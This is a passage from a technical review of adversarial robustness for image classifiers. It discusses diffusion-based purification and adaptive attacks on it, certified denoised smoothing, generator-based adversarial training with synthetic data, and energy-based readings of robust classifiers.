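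Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, blamed some of these failures on the generative models of the time. GANs miss parts of the data distribution, and energy-based models produce poor samples. Diffusion models do better on both counts, and they are already trained to remove noise from images. The resulting defence, DiffPure, became the standard one of its kind. Blau and colleagues developed a very similar method at the same time, according to *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023).

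DiffPure does not search for a nearby image. It first adds Gaussian noise ε to the input, up to a chosen time t*:

x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

where α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* increases. It then runs the diffusion model's denoising process from t* back to 0 and classifies the result. The noise is meant to drown the perturbation while leaving enough of the picture for the model to reconstruct.

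Choosing t* is a compromise, because too little noise leaves the perturbation in place and too much may lead the model to change what the image shows, such as turning a cat into a dog. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images get closer as the noise increases. The proof doesn't establish how much noise is enough, and practical levels may be far too low for the theorem to help.

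Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used a schedule with 1,000 noise steps. After 100 of them, α is about 0.90. If pixels run from −1 to 1 inside the model, as they usually do, the noise has a standard deviation of about 43/255 on the ordinary scale, five times the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. But the perturbation is a pattern coordinated across pixels. A change of 8/255 in all 3,072 values has a length of 1.74, while the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.17 along any one direction, so the perturbation is about ten standard deviations long. Someone who knew the pattern could easily detect it under the noise, so DiffPure works only if the denoiser and the classifier don't respond to it.

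As Lee and Kim increased the noise from 30 to 300 steps, clean accuracy fell throughout, while robust accuracy rose at first. *NADD* (2026) argues that existing methods tend to keep the noise low to preserve clean images, and that this limits their robustness against strong attacks. GDMP steers the denoising towards the input image so that the result keeps more of it, but the result may also keep more of the perturbation.

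The first results again favoured purification. Nie and colleagues reported that its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was up to 5.44 percentage points higher than that of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and up to 7.68 points higher on ImageNet. Against types of attack not used in the adversarial training, the lead was up to 36 points.

### Stricter tests of diffusion purification

Nie and colleagues knew about hidden gradients and tried to avoid them, but memory was an obstacle. Denoising runs a large network many times, and the ordinary way of computing a gradient stores the results of every run. They instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation and uses an amount of memory that doesn't grow with the length of the process. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on how accurately a numerical solver handles both equations.

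Lee and Kim replaced the attacker's copy of the purifier with one that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. An ordinary gradient through this surrogate fits in memory. It is only approximately the gradient of the real defence, but it worked much better. They tested DiffPure on 512 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255, using 200 steps of PGD and averaging each gradient over 20 random draws:

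| Attack on DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.45% |
| PGD with adjoint gradients | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack with surrogate gradients | 63.60% |
| PGD with surrogate gradients | 46.84% |

The defence is the same in every row. AutoAttack, the standard suite for ordinary networks, overestimated robustness by almost 17 points compared with plain PGD. BPDA, which had broken PixelDefend, was the least effective attack here. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) suggests this is because diffusion purifiers change the structure even of clean images, so computing the gradient as if the purifier did nothing is a bad approximation.

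Accuracy fell further for other purifiers. GDMP dropped from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%, and DISCO, which restores images with a different kind of network, dropped from 47.18% to 0%. DiffPure still kept 79.45% accuracy under the strongest attack tried with an L2 budget of 0.5, but it was much weaker against the larger L∞ perturbations.

Later attackers found ways to compute the gradient more completely. *DiffAttack* (2023) targets the combination of vanishing gradients, memory limits and randomness that had defeated general-purpose attacks. *ADBM* (2024) reports an accuracy of 45.83% for a version of DiffPure that was published with 71.29% and had kept 51.13% under Lee and Kim's procedure. The 46.84% in the table comes from a different set-up, so it is not directly comparable with these figures. Even so, the results put the true accuracy at least 25 points below the first claim.

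DiffPure's robust accuracy of about 46% is still far better than PixelDefend's 9%, but adversarial training had reached about the same level years earlier. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% for Mądry and colleagues' network at almost the same budget. By 2023, adversarially trained networks that also used generated images had a robust accuracy of around 70% in Chen and colleagues' tests. The attacks differ, but DiffPure has clearly lost its early lead over adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

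Even the 46% may be too high. DiffPure uses fresh noise each time, so the same image can get different labels on different tries. In *DiffBreak* (2025), Andre Kassis, Urs Hengartner and Yaoliang Yu therefore object to tests that purify each adversarial image only once. If an image fools the system on 20% of tries, it will usually be classified correctly in a single test, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. They also argue that gradient-based attacks steer the diffusion model itself, so that its output moves towards the wrong class. A majority vote over several purified copies helped somewhat, but they found perturbations that defeated the vote too.

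*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* mapped how purifiers respond to small changes and found that they rarely restored the original response. More often, they smoothed or redirected the perturbation. These results fit poorly with the idea that purification recovers the original image.

The quality of testing still varies. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes randomness and the computation needed for full gradients as the main obstacles to a reliable evaluation. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) reports that DiffPure and a newer purifier substantially restore accuracy on ImageNet, but its adversarial images came from attacking an undefended ResNet-50, with no gradients through the purifier. That test is useful for judging robustness to attackers who don't know about the defence, but it provides little evidence of robustness to those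 who do.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests defences for AI agents that read images of web pages, shows how much less accurate a defended system can be when the attacker knows about the defence. On 60 shopping pages, accuracy with JPEG compression was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about it and 8.3% against one who did. With added Gaussian noise, accuracy was 39.6% and 12.1%, respectively. These transformations take little compute and are not generative models, and the sample is small, but the drop is large in both cases.

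### A version with a proof

Noise and a denoiser can also give a certificate of robustness, as Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022). They built on denoised smoothing, a method Hadi Salman and colleagues proposed in 2020, which is randomised smoothing with a denoiser between the noise and the classifier. The program adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, denoises each copy with one run of a ready-made diffusion model, and passes the results to an ordinary classifier, whose predictions are counted as votes.

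Ordinary classifiers do badly on very noisy images, so researchers had usually trained special ones for randomised smoothing. Removing the noise first with a diffusion model lets them use an ordinary classifier, and neither network needs further training. They only have to pick the diffusion step at which the noise matches σ, which is where (1 − α)/α = σ², with σ measured on the model's own pixel scale.

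This looks a lot like DiffPure, but the proof covers the vote over many noisy copies, and DiffPure has no vote. The certified L2 radius follows the same formula as for smoothed diffusion classifiers. If the winning label gets a share of at least p of the votes, and the other labels together get the rest, it simplifies to

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

The proof treats the denoiser and the classifier together as one function and assumes nothing about either. It holds whether or not their gradients are hidden, and whether or not the denoised images lie on the data manifold. A better diffusion model helps only by making the copies easier to classify, which raises p.

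Choosing σ involves much the same compromise as choosing t*. To certify a radius of 0.5, the winner needs 97.7% of the votes if σ = 0.25, 84.1% if σ = 0.5 and 69.1% if σ = 1. More noise lowers the share required but makes each copy harder to recognise. Estimating the share from a sample also limits the radius. If 10,000 copies all agree, one can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of 1.6 for σ = 0.5.

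The formula also explains why nobody has a certificate of this kind for DiffPure's usual setting. At the noise level in the earlier example, σ = 0.17, a certified radius of 1.74 would require the winning class to receive all but about one in 10²⁴ votes.

On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues certified 71% accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best certified result. But that radius is small for ImageNet images. A perturbation with an L2 length of 0.5, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, changes each pixel value by about a third of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. The usual L∞ budget for ImageNet, 4/255, allows a perturbation with twelve times that L2 length.

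## Training classifiers on generated attacks and generated images

A purifier or a generative classifier has to run its generative model on every image it labels. Researchers can instead use a generator only during training, which leaves an ordinary classifier that runs quickly and can be tested with standard attacks. Some have trained the generator to produce perturbations, replacing the usual attack in adversarial training. Others have used it to produce ordinary images that enlarge the training set, which has worked much better.

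### Learning to attack

FGSM follows a fixed rule: take the gradient of the loss and keep only its signs. Lee, Han and Lee (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, replaced the rule with a network. Their generator G receives the gradient Δ of the correct label's probability with respect to the image, and turns it into a perturbation G(Δ). It learns to minimise

p(y | x + G(Δ)) + c‖G(Δ)‖₂²

The first term is small when the perturbation makes the correct label y improbable. The second penalises large perturbations. If the constant c is too low, the perturbations become huge, and if it is too high, they vanish. The classifier minimises an equal mixture of its losses on x and x + G(Δ), and training alternates between the two networks, one step each.

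The generator and classifier are trained alternately, as in a GAN, but the classifier replaces the discriminator and neither loss depends on whether an image looks real. The generator therefore learns the classifier's weaknesses and nothing about the data distribution.

With a small network on CIFAR-10, this training raised accuracy on unaltered images from 77.5% to 80.3%, averaged over 50 runs. Training on fast-gradient examples gave about 78%. The evidence on robustness is weaker, because Lee and colleagues tested their classifier only with a single-step gradient attack, and a network that resists such attacks may not resist PGD at all.

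Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, did include a discriminator. Their generator, AdvGAN, receives the image itself and produces a perturbation G(x) to fool a fixed target network. It minimises L_adv + αL_GAN + βL_hinge, where α and β are weights:

- L_adv is the target network's loss on x + G(x) when a chosen wrong label counts as correct;
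- L_GAN is the GAN value function, with a discriminator that tries to tell x + G(x) from real images;
- L_hinge = max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c) penalises any perturbation longer than c.

On MNIST, the attack succeeded 98.3% of the time with all three terms and 91.1% without L_GAN. A trained AdvGAN produces 1,000 adversarial examples in under 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for an attack that optimises each image separately. Xiao and colleagues suggested using these examples for adversarial training but did not try it.

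### Why gradient attacks remained the usual choice

A trained generator's speed is less useful in adversarial training than it seems, because the classifier changes at every step and the generator has to keep learning. Lee and colleagues reported that their method took three to four times as long as training with the fast gradient method. Training against seven PGD steps also takes about four times as long as FGSM training, because it needs about eight passes through the network per update instead of two. On this rough count, the generator saves little or no time compared with PGD.

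PGD also solves a separate problem for each image, using the classifier's current gradients, whereas a generator has to learn one rule for all images. If the generator's training lags behind the classifier's, or it keeps producing the same few patterns, the classifier can learn to resist those patterns and remain vulnerable to others. The generator's perturbations may also exceed the budget, since the penalties above only discourage large ones. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021) prevents this with an output layer that keeps perturbations within ε. It also argues for generators on the grounds that multi-step gradient attacks tend to lack diversity.

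Learned attackers have not been clearly stronger either. Xiao and colleagues' learned attack reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' public MNIST network to 88.93%, while the PGD attack they compared it with reduced it to 93.66%. But Mądry and colleagues had already reduced their own network's accuracy to 89.3% by restarting PGD from 20 points. *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019) trained a classifier against generators that received an image, random noise or a label, and reported robustness to black-box attacks, which is much easier to achieve than robustness to white-box attacks.

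*Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) still described training against PGD as the most common defence. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) instead used Langevin steps for the inner step, which follow the gradient with some noise added.

### Misclassified images made from scratch

A generator can also create an image from scratch that a classifier gets wrong. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, argued that attackers have no reason to limit themselves to small changes to an existing image. Someone who wants to fool a car's classifier could make a new stop sign with a different font or size instead of putting stickers on an old one.

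Let f(x) be the classifier's label for an image and o(x) the label a person would give it. Song and colleagues drop the requirement that x lie within ε of a correctly classified test image. They call x an unrestricted adversarial example if it looks legitimate to people and

o(x) ≠ f(x)

Unrestricted adversarial examples include every ordinary adversarial example and every mistake on a natural photograph, intended or not. Robust accuracy no longer has a clear meaning, because there is no perturbation budget to search within and no original image to start from. Any imperfect classifier has unrestricted adversarial examples, so what matters is how easily an attacker can find them. Testing also takes more work, because researchers can't assume that an image keeps its original label, as they do when the perturbation budget is small. People have to look at each image and say what it shows.

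To find such images, Song and colleagues train a GAN whose generator g takes a random vector z and a label y. For an image of a 3 that the target classifier calls a 7, they search for a z that minimises the sum of three terms. The first is the target classifier's loss on g(z, 3) with 7 as the label. The second keeps z near a random starting vector, so that different searches give different images. The third is the loss of a separate classifier, trained with the GAN, with 3 as the label, which helps keep the image a 3. Five people then label each image, and the majority vote decides its class.

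The attack fooled classifiers that withstand small perturbations. One MNIST classifier was certified to misclassify no more than 5.8% of images under any perturbation of up to 0.1 per pixel. People confirmed the intended digit in 88.8% of the generated images that it misclassified. The figure was 85.2% for Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which the best published attack with small perturbations fooled on only 10.4% of test images.

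These percentages are not comparable, as Song and colleagues partly acknowledge. The 10.4% is a share of test images, while the 85.2% is the share of apparently successful generated attacks that people judged to belong to the class, so it does not measure how common such mistakes are. The certificate also remains valid, because it never covered images of this kind.

Most of the images were specific to the network they were made to fool. Song and colleagues took the confirmed images that fooled the adversarially trained network and tested them on an ordinarily trained network with the same architecture, which labelled 95.1% of them correctly. So adversarial training had protected the first network against small changes without removing its other mistakes, and the ordinarily trained network made different mistakes.

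### Adding ordinary images to the training set

Generators have been more successful when they supply training images and PGD produces the attacks. A robust classifier must correctly classify every permitted perturbation of an image. Schmidt and colleagues' results suggest that learning to do this takes many more examples than learning to classify unperturbed images, so more data should help.

Adversarial training works better with additional photographs. On CIFAR-10, its best published results at the time were a robust accuracy of 57.14% without them and 65.87% with extra images from a large web collection. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, asked whether a generator trained only on the original 50,000 images could provide the same benefit.

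Their method has three steps:

1. Train a generative model and an ordinary, non-robust classifier on the original training set.
2. Generate a large number of images and have the ordinary classifier label them.
3. Train a new classifier adversarially on a mixture of original and generated images.

The last step minimises

α × (adversarial loss on original images) + (1 − α) × (adversarial loss on generated images)

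where α is the share of original images in each batch.

A fragile classifier can label the generated images used to train a robust one, because it labels each image before the attack perturbs it, and it is 95.68% accurate on unaltered images. Randomly generated images are also unlikely to be adversarial examples for it, since even strong black-box attacks need thousands of tries to find one. Labelling errors do some harm. With a labeller that was only 74.47% accurate, the largest network reached 59.83% robust accuracy instead of 63.58%, though 59.83% was still above the previous record.

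The gains in robust accuracy were mostly larger than those in clean accuracy. For each dataset, the table compares the best model trained with diffusion images to a similar model trained without them. The L∞ budget was 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Robust accuracy with generated images | Change in robust accuracy | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 66.10% | +8.96 | +3.45 |
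| CIFAR-100 | 33.49% | +3.46 | −0.40 |
| SVHN | 60.90% | +4.07 | +1.28 |
| TinyImageNet | 26.66% | +5.10 | +9.39 |
| ImageNet | 45.30% | +0.86 | +0.04 |

TinyImageNet is the exception, but the generator used for it was trained on the full ImageNet dataset, from which TinyImageNet is drawn. The generated images therefore added information that the smaller training set lacked, and clean accuracy improved too.

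These results are easier to trust than most purification results because the finished classifier has no random step or inner loop that could hide its gradients. Gowal and colleagues ran AutoAttack together with another strong gradient attack. Square Attack, AutoAttack's black-box component, found no adversarial examples that the gradient attacks had missed.

### What makes a generator useful

Gowal and colleagues compared five generators on CIFAR-10, taking a million images from each and using the best mixture of real and generated images for each. The simplest generator was a Gaussian fitted to each class, which produces coloured blurs. The other four were VDVAE, a variational autoencoder; BigGAN and StyleGAN2, which are GANs; and DDPM, a diffusion model. The same network trained without generated images had an average robust accuracy of 54.44%.

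| Generator | FID (lower is better) | Images closest to another generated image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian per class | 117.62 | 99.65% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 75.89% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 70.22% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 44.65% | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 41.54% | 60.73% |

StyleGAN2 has a better FID than the diffusion model but gives a smaller gain. The third column may help explain why. Gowal and colleagues pooled equal numbers of generated, training and test images, and found each generated image's nearest neighbour in a trained network's feature space. With a perfect generator, about a third of the neighbours would come from each group. For most of BigGAN's images, the nearest neighbour is another BigGAN image, which suggests they lack variety or lie far from real photographs.

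The difference is clearer when networks are trained only on generated images. A network trained only on diffusion images reached 58.43% robust accuracy on real test images, higher than one trained only on the original images. A network trained only on BigGAN images reached 43.34%. It was over 50 points more accurate on new BigGAN images than on real ones, so it had learned to be robust on BigGAN's distribution rather than the real one.

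Standard data augmentation has the opposite fault of adding too little that is new. Mixup, for example, blends pairs of training images, and 90% of the resulting images have a training image as their nearest neighbour. Earlier researchers had found that mixup did not improve robust accuracy.

*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021), by Vikash Sehwag and colleagues, also found that diffusion images help more than GAN images. On CIFAR-10, generated images raised robust accuracy by up to 7.5 points under L∞ attacks. To predict which generator would help most, Sehwag and colleagues trained discriminators to tell real images from generated ones while an attacker perturbed both. If a small perturbation makes the discriminator fail, the two distributions are close in the sense that matters for robustness. The rate at which the discriminator's success fell as the perturbations grew correctly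 predicted the generators' ranking. An ordinary discriminator would be a worse guide, because it can rely on faint differences that a robust classifier should ignore. Using these discriminator scores to select generated images also improved the results.

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a newer diffusion model with a lower FID, which needs only about 20 denoising steps per image. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, robust accuracy reached 70.69% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100, beating the previous records by 4.58 and 8.03 points. With an L2 budget of 0.5, it reached 84.86% on CIFAR-10. All these results beat earlier ones that had used additional real photographs.

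### Whether the number of images explains the gain

A sceptic could say that these results have little to do with modelling the data, because the generator supplies more images, images from any other source might work as well, and the classifier still learns only p(y | x).

Gowal and colleagues generally found that robust accuracy rose with the number of generated images, whichever generator they used. Even the Gaussian blurs, which are a poor model of photographs, added 0.93 points when they made up a fifth of each batch. That gain is small, given that repeated training runs without generated images varied with a standard deviation of 0.39 points.

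In the comparison of five generators, each supplied a million images but the gains ranged from 0.93 to 6.29 points, so quantity cannot be the whole explanation. Nor can realism, since VDVAE's images are far more realistic than the blurs but their gain was only 0.14 points larger.

Gowal and colleagues' theory explains part of this pattern. If the classifier had unlimited capacity, the generator would not need to match the data distribution, as long as it had some chance of producing every realistic image, the labels were right, and it did not produce adversarial examples for the labeller. A classifier with limited capacity has to concentrate on realistic images, so the generator's distribution should be as close as possible to the real one.

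One experiment used BigGAN's images as the real data and trained networks on a mixture of 99% blurs and 1% BigGAN images. When the 1% covered all ten classes, the largest network was 17.37 points more robust than a small ResNet-18. Large networks can apparently learn from a few good images among many poor ones. This makes it harder to say how good a generator has to be, because that depends on the classifier.

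It is also unclear how much of the best CIFAR-10 result came from the additional generated images. Robust accuracy rose from 63.58% to 66.10% when Gowal and colleagues increased the number of diffusion images from one million to 100 million, but they also trained for five times as long. On ImageNet, where generated images made up 20% of each batch, the gain was 2.27 points after 100 epochs but only 0.86 after 200, so some of the early advantage may have come from faster learning. With a smaller network, the gain was 0.18 points.

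When the generator has seen only the original training set, its samples contain no new observations of the world. Their benefit must come from assumptions built into the generator and its training, such as how the parts of an image fit together, which adversarial training of a classifier does not exploit by itself. In that sense, the gain does come from modelling the data. The diffusion results suggest that some generative models generalise in a way that is useful for robustness, despite Goodfellow's doubts about training on GAN samples.

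A generative model can provide useful representations as well as samples. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) adds an objective to adversarial training that aligns the classifier's internal representations with those of a diffusion model. This consistently improved results across several datasets and settings, although the diffusion model's representations were only partially robust. The classifier remains discriminative, but extra images alone do not explain the improvement.

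### The best scores and their limits

Progress on CIFAR-10 has slowed since Wang and colleagues' result. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Their clean accuracy was 93.68%, still about 20 points higher. Like the earlier records, their result depends on synthetic images that vastly outnumber the real ones. In Gowal and colleagues' largest experiment, generated images already made up 99.95% of the distinct training images.

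Sajjad Amini and colleagues reported slightly higher figures in *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies existing robust networks after training. Robust accuracy rose to 75.28% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, it rose from 59.56% to 62.12%, with clean accuracy of about 79%. The method suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. This flattens the network's response much as rounding does, so an adaptive attack might lower these scores. Newer models may have surpassed them.

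Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how robust accuracy depends on the size of the classifier, the number of training images and the quality of the generated ones. They predicted that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%, and that approaching this by scaling alone would take an impractical amount of computation. In a small study, people also labelled only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because some perturbations within the budget had changed what the image showed. If that estimate is right, the usual perturbation budget on CIFAR-10 is slightly too large, and classifiers should not be expected to reach 100% robust accuracy.

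The best networks are well short of 90% too. Salvatore and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that neural networks were still far less robust than human vision. They also noted that robust networks are much less confident than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 test images that they label correctly, robust networks are typically 60–70% confident, while ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident.

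## Why robust classifiers can generate images

An attack on an ordinary network adds what looks like faint static to a picture. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues altered images to fool adversarially trained networks, and recognisable features of the wrong class appeared in the images. The input gradient of a robust network looks like the class it points towards. Nobody had trained these networks to model images, so robustness seems to give a classifier some of the abilities of a generative model.

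### Drawing with a classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used these gradients to generate images. They trained a ResNet-50 adversarially with small L2 budgets, then made an image of class y in two steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian to the training images of class y and draw a starting image from it, which is a coloured blur.
2. Take 60 gradient steps on the pixels to lower the classifier's loss for label y, staying within a fixed L2 distance of the blur.

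This is a targeted PGD attack with a much larger budget. The CIFAR-10 network was trained against perturbations of length up to 0.5, but the drawing can move up to 30, enough to change every colour value by half its range. For ImageNet, the limits are 3 in training and 40 in drawing. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, a length of 40 changes each value by only a tenth of its range, so the broad patches of colour probably come from the blur and the detail from the classifier.

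Santurkar and colleagues compared the results with BigGAN, then the leading GAN for ImageNet. The Inception Score is higher when a separate trained classifier labels each image confidently and the images together cover many classes.

| | Training images | BigGAN | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception Score, CIFAR-10 (higher is better) | 11.2 | 9.22 | 7.5 |
| Inception Score, ImageNet | 331.9 | 233.1 | 259.0 |
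| FID, ImageNet (lower is better) | – | 7.4 | 36.0 |

On ImageNet, the robust classifier's images beat BigGAN's on Inception Score but do much worse on FID. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their images are essentially adversarial examples. Adversarial examples transfer between networks, so the classifier used to compute the Inception Score also labels these images very confidently, which raises the score. FID is harder to improve in this way. The classifier that generated the ImageNet images was only 45% accurate.

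The same gradients can fill in missing parts of a photograph and turn sketches into pictures or horses into zebras. They can also sharpen enlarged photographs, although the results were only slightly better than those of ordinary interpolation on a standard measure of reconstruction error (21.53 against 21.30 decibels).

### The energy in a classifier's scores

If f_y(x) is the score a network gives to label y, the softmax function turns the scores into p(y | x). Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, pointed out that the same scores can also define a joint distribution over images and labels:

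p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z

Adding this up over the labels gives a distribution over images, with its own energy:

p(x) = Σ_y exp(f_y(x)) / Z, so E(x) = −log Σ_y exp(f_y(x))

Dividing the first formula by the second cancels Z and gives the softmax. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes this as a general property of energy-based models: a joint and a conditional distribution can share one energy function and differ only in their normalising constant.

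Salimans and colleagues had used the same sum in their GAN discriminator, where it measured how probable an image was relative to the generator's output. In a joint model, it measures how probable one image is relative to another. If one image has scores of 2 and 0 and another has −3 and −5, their label probabilities are the same, but the first image is 148 times as probable.

Ordinary classifier training does not make this p(x) follow the data. Adding 100 to both scores of one image would multiply its probability by e¹⁰⁰ without changing the label probabilities or the cross-entropy loss. Grathwohl and colleagues added a second objective that makes p(x) follow the data.

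### Training by sampling

They called the result a joint energy-based model, or JEM, and trained it to maximise

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

The first term is the usual cross-entropy with its sign reversed. The second, as with Boltzmann machines, needs samples from the current model at every update. To draw them, Grathwohl and colleagues used Langevin dynamics:

x ← x − (α/2) ∇E(x) + noise

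They took 20 such steps for every update of the weights, and each step takes about as much computation as an update of an ordinary classifier. They kept a store of 10,000 earlier samples so that 20 steps would be enough, usually continuing from one of those samples and restarting from random noise 5% of the time. Without the store, they needed at least 80 steps, and training still diverged eventually.

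Training with the store also diverged regularly. Now and then a stored image had a far higher energy than the rest, and its gradient overwhelmed all the others. Clipping the gradients or ignoring such images either failed to help or made the model worse. Grathwohl and colleagues mostly went back to a saved copy of the model and tried a different random seed, or took more sampling steps late in training.

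On CIFAR-10, JEM was 92.9% accurate, against 95.8% for an ordinary Wide ResNet. Most of the difference came from leaving out batch normalisation, a standard training aid, which by itself lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 2.2 points. Splitting the training objective into log p(y | x) and log p(x) mattered much more, since training on log p(x | y) instead reduced accuracy to 30.1%.

JEM's images had an FID of 38.4, worse than SN-GAN's 25.5. JEM's score also makes its samples look better than they were overall, because it covers only the tenth that the model labelled most confidently.

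Grathwohl and colleagues attacked JEM with PGD on 300 images. They also tried a form of purification, in which the model takes up to ten sampling steps from the input before classifying it. The attacker had access to the gradients through those steps, averaged over the noise. JEM resisted much better than an ordinary network, and better still with more sampling steps, but at many perturbation sizes it was less robust than an adversarially trained one. Later tests found JEM less robust. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured a robust accuracy of 4.28% under AutoAttack, lower than in Chen and colleagues' comparison.

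JEM did better at generating images from noise. Grathwohl and colleagues changed the pixels until each network assigned a probability above 90% to "car". The ordinary network's images still looked like unstructured noise. The adversarially trained network's images had some structure but looked unrealistic, while JEM's contained parts of cars.

### An attack step and a sampling step

To sample an image of class y from a joint model, one follows the gradient of log p(x, y). Since Z does not depend on x, this is the gradient of the score f_y(x):

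sampling: x ← x + a ∇f_y(x) + noise

A targeted attack that wants the label y follows the gradient of log p(y | x) instead:

attack: x ← x + a ∇log p(y | x), then back within the budget

The rule log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x) connects the two:

∇f_y(x) = ∇log p(y | x) + ∇log p(x)

An attack step is therefore a sampling step without noise and without the part that makes an image more probable overall. The missing noise is a small difference in practice, because JEM's sampler adds very little. At JEM's step size, correct Langevin dynamics requires noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4, on pixels that run from −1 to 1. Grathwohl and colleagues used 0.01, which makes their sampler almost plain gradient ascent, and they acknowledge that it no longer samples correctly from the model's distribution.

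Adding noise to an attack can also make it a genuine sampler, but of a different distribution. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang and colleagues use Langevin dynamics to draw adversarial examples from a product of two distributions, one favouring images close to the original photograph and the other favouring images with a high classification loss. The product is therefore a distribution over the classifier's mistakes near one photograph rather than over photographs in general.

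Adversarial training and JEM training also update the weights in similar ways. Grathwohl and colleagues observe that both use gradients to find an image that strongly activates some output, then change the weights to reduce that activation. Suppose an attack has lowered the probability of the right label, "3", to 0.2, with scores of 0 for "3" and 1.39 for "7". The cross-entropy loss pushes the first score up and the second down by equal amounts. If each moves by 0.08, the sum of exponentials falls from 5 to about 4.8, and the altered image becomes slightly less probable under the energy-based reading, just as JEM training makes the model's own samples less probable.

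Several groups have built on this resemblance. According to Jiang and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues (2021) first showed that adversarial training and energy-based learning rely on similar contrasts, though they change the energy differently. *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability* (2022) provides a single probabilistic framework for adversarial training and for sampling from the trained network, with or without labels. Mujtaba Hussain Mirza and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding more light on robust classifiers under the lens of energy-based models*, used the energies to study how targeted and untargeted attacks affect adversarial training.

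Adversarial training does not teach the network p(x), however, so calling it approximate energy-based learning goes too far if that is what the term means. Like the ordinary loss, the adversarial loss depends only on differences between scores. In the example above, the sum of exponentials fell, but the loss would have been just as low if the sum had risen. Adversarial training compares labels for the same image, whereas maximum likelihood compares real images with generated ones.

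A two-class version of adversarial training comes closer to modelling the data. *Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training* (Yin, Li and Rohde, 2022) found that it learns an energy function that models the support of the data distribution, the region where data occur. A model of the support is less complete than a density, which also gives the relative probabilities of images within that region.

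### An explanation without a learned density

In *Which Models Have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), Suraj Srinivas, Sebastian Bordt and Himabindu Lakkaraju proposed the simpler explanation that gradients look like natural changes when a network is more robust to perturbations off the data manifold than along it.

Suppose photographs near a given CIFAR-10 image vary in only 10 of the 3,072 possible directions. A gradient pointing in a random direction would have about 0.3% of its squared length along those 10, and would look like static. If training removes the network's response to the other 3,062 directions, any remaining gradient must lie along those 10. Moving the image along this gradient changes it much as one photograph differs from another, although the network has learned nothing about how common each photograph is.

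The two accounts overlap, because Srinivas and colleagues also show that Bayes-optimal classifiers have this kind of robustness, and a perfect joint model would contain such a classifier. Class-like gradients are therefore consistent with both accounts, but some other observations can distinguish between them.

Srinivas and colleagues found class-like gradients in networks made robust by gradient penalties or randomised smoothing, as well as by PGD training. Gradient penalties and randomised smoothing don't search for altered images to serve as a model's samples, which counts against the idea that the contrast in adversarial training is essential. Defenders of the energy-based reading can partly answer this objection because, as Grathwohl and colleagues note, penalising gradients resembles score matching, another method of training energy-based models.

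Srinivas and colleagues describe a regime in which networks become so robust that their gradients look less natural again. Their account predicts this, because the gradients of a network that is insensitive to changes both along the data manifold and off it give no useful direction to follow.

The clearest evidence comes from changing the images that sampling starts from. Jiang and colleagues report that WEAT, the robust classifier of Mirza and colleagues, produced samples with an FID of 30.74 from starting images based on a principal component analysis. With the same weights, the FID was 177.92 from the kind of starting images that other joint models use. If the classifier had learned a good p(x), sampling should have depended much less on the starting point. The result is easier to explain if the classifier's gradients are useful near natural images and unreliable elsewhere.

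Superposition may also contribute. Gorton and Lewis argue that perturbations look like noise because they activate many unrelated features that interfere with the target. A robust network with fewer overlapping features should then have less noisy gradients. They did not apply this argument to image generation, and nobody seems to have tested whether it adds anything to the off-manifold account.

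### One network for three tasks

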